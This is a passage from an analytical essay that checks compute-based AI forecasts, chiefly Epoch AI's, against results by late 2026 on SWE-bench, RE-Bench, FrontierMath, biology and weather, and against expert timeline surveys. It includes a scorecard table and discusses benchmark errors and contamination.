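| Biology: predicting molecules | −− | ++ | ++ | −− |
| Biology: desk research | − | + | ++ | + |
| Weather prediction | ? | ++ | + | + |

The reliability ratings depend mostly on how easily someone can check the output. Easy checking also helped coding assistants spread quickly. It may take an expensive laboratory experiment to discover that a prediction about how two molecules interact is wrong, and such experiments are also the main source of new data.

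Cost looks manageable everywhere because the price of a given level of AI performance had been falling by a factor of ten or more each year. The authors also estimated that the world would have about 600 million H100-equivalents by 2030. Giving every remote worker the use of one would take about 250 million of them.

The table offers predictions about individual fields, which compute figures cannot provide. It implies that software engineers should adopt AI first and that experimental biology should lag even if models do well on its benchmarks. So far, the evidence on coding assistants and drug trials fits that ordering. Mathematics has done better than its question mark in the table suggested. The paper reported little practical success there in 2025 and said mathematicians might need to change how they work, but by August 2026 a quarter of mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI.

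### Software: a benchmark that broke

*AI in 2030* projected that models would solve SWE-bench Verified in 2026. The benchmark has 500 real problems from open-source software, each with tests that check whether a proposed fix works. The best score was about 70% when the forecast came out, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 80.9% in November of that year.

In February 2026, OpenAI released an audit of 138 of the benchmark's problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of those had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September.

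The audit implies that at least 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, had faulty tests. A model that fixed every problem correctly could therefore score as little as 84%. A higher score might mean that the model was better, or that it had memorised what the faulty tests required. The forecast assumed that 100% was attainable, although it came with a warning that errors in a benchmark might prevent a perfect score. It would be unfair to call the forecast right or wrong, because the benchmark stopped measuring the skill before the year ended.

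The other software forecast is that in 2027 models will solve RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks that take a person about eight hours. METR's results suggest that this is cautious. On METR's revised set of tasks, GPT-5 had a time horizon of about three and a half hours in August 2025, and an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had one of at least 16 hours by March 2026. The horizon grew more than fourfold in seven months, but would only have doubled at the 3.3× a year that Epoch AI cited as the recent trend. However, a time horizon is the length of task at which a model has a 50% chance of success, and that success rate is still some way from a top score on RE-Bench.

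The paper also forecast that AI assistants would make researchers at least 10–20% more productive at desk work by 2030. It based this on early trials of coding assistants, though it noted that one of the most careful trials had found a 20% slowdown. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180% and software releases by 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. Programmers have already passed the forecast minimum if productivity is measured by releases, but the gain has yet to appear in downloads, which may better reflect the value of the work.

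### Mathematics: earlier than forecast

FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check. One forecast based on compute was that models could solve it "as early as 2027". Tier 4 contains the benchmark's hardest problems, and the best model solved about 5% of them when Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. QbitAI reported that Astra then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

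Astra was tested on a different set of problems. In June 2026 Epoch AI replaced the benchmark after finding errors in 42% of its problems across all tiers, and the new Tier 4 has 43 problems instead of 50. Correcting the errors also made a perfect score possible. The change makes a precise comparison impossible but cannot explain the rise. Astra's score corresponds to 42 correct answers, and if the new tier had included seven more problems and Astra had failed them all, it would still have scored 84%.

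There are good reasons to treat the FrontierMath result with caution. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has access to many of its problems, though Epoch AI holds some back. Epoch AI also made the forecast, owns the benchmark and announced the result. *AI in 2030* itself warns that, because a program must be able to check every answer, a model may sometimes find the right one by trial and error, without the reasoning a mathematician would want.

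The more important development was in proving new theorems, for which the forecast had set no date. It gave proving a substantial new theorem without help as an example of a task on which AI showed little improvement with scale, and said it was unclear when this would change, but plausible before 2030. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify each step, but OpenAI warned that results without such proofs might contain errors. Mathematicians will need time to judge how many of the results are new and important. If even a few of the verified ones are new and important, the capability arrived about a year after a careful forecast found no trend from which to predict it.

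### Biology and weather

Most of the biology forecasts are for 2030. Epoch AI expects models to be able to answer open-ended questions about laboratory procedures by then, though this forecast is very uncertain. It expects them to predict how small molecules bind to proteins somewhat sooner. Predicting whether any two proteins will interact should take longer, because current methods produce many false positives.

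The forecast's clearest claim is that drugs not yet in trials when it came out will not be approved by 2030, because trials and approval take so long. According to the forecast, AI has more room to help before trials begin, since one study found a median of 28 years between the first research on a new kind of drug target and the first trial in people.

Progress in early research may be hard to score. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. A group in Copenhagen then told *The New York Times* that it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude.

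AI already beats conventional methods at forecasting weather, and the paper predicts that it will get better at forecasting rare events such as hurricanes. The prediction includes no threshold or year, so no outcome by 2030 could clearly refute it. The paper also predicts that further gains will depend mainly on better data, because weather models such as GraphCast need little compute to train.

### The scorecard

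| Forecast | Claim | Position by October 2026 | Evidence for compute as a guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | transformative AI, median about 2050 | open, but effective compute grew much faster than she expected | none yet |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | AI able to do an AI researcher's work by 2027 | open, with partial automation by the companies' own measures | weak, because he put no number on "unhobbling" |
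| Epoch AI, 2025 | SWE-bench solved in 2026 | no fair verdict, because of faulty tests | none |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | RE-Bench solved in 2027 | open, and probably on schedule or early | partial at most |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | FrontierMath solved as early as 2027 | Tier 4 solved in September 2026, on a corrected set | partial at most |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | AI answers open-ended biology questions by 2030 | open | none yet |
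| Epoch AI, 2025 | little AI effect on drugs approved by 2030 | open, no sign against it | none, because the claim depends on trial times |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | better weather prediction | too vague to score | none |

Only one dated claim about a capability has clearly come true, and it came true early. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report that forecasters in general have too few settled predictions to learn how far to trust their methods, and that nobody independent has tested the most influential compute-based models. Language models wrote the first draft of the review, and the human researchers checked and revised it.

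The FrontierMath result is only partial evidence for forecasting from compute, because the forecast extrapolated past scores. Epoch AI would answer that scores kept rising because developers kept adding compute. In its view, this holds even for reasoning models, since reinforcement learning began to work well only once models were large enough. That may be right, but a forecaster can't predict when progress will come just from knowing that it requires compute. Separating the effect of compute from the trend over time would require a period when compute departed from its usual growth. GPT-5 is the closest case, and the trend over time was a better predictor there than the trend in compute.

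### What the experts expected

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters. Its members can use any evidence they like, so their forecasts are a useful comparison for those built on compute. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If it arrives by then, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The definition requires AI to outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

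Multiplying the experts' answers gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050. Cotra's 2020 model gave 47% for a different but similarly demanding event. Alexander places current opinion between the late 2020s and the 2040s and regards Cotra's date as no longer plausible, but that standard would also rule out the forecasts of half of a large expert panel. Sarma's review cites a separate survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. Wording the question as full automation of all jobs moved the same researchers' date by 69 years, to 2116.

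Experts have generally been too cautious on nearer-term questions. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached it in July 2025. After seeing the hardest of the original FrontierMath problems, the mathematician Terence Tao thought that solving them in the near term would take a specialist, or a graduate student working with AI and algebra software. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks recent benchmark results show that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

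A simple curve fitted to benchmark scores therefore predicted progress in mathematics more accurately than most experts did, though it too underestimated the pace. The panel could still be right about 2050. A benchmark has a fixed set of problems and a clear end, while the panel's question covers every desk job, including work that nobody has yet built a test for.
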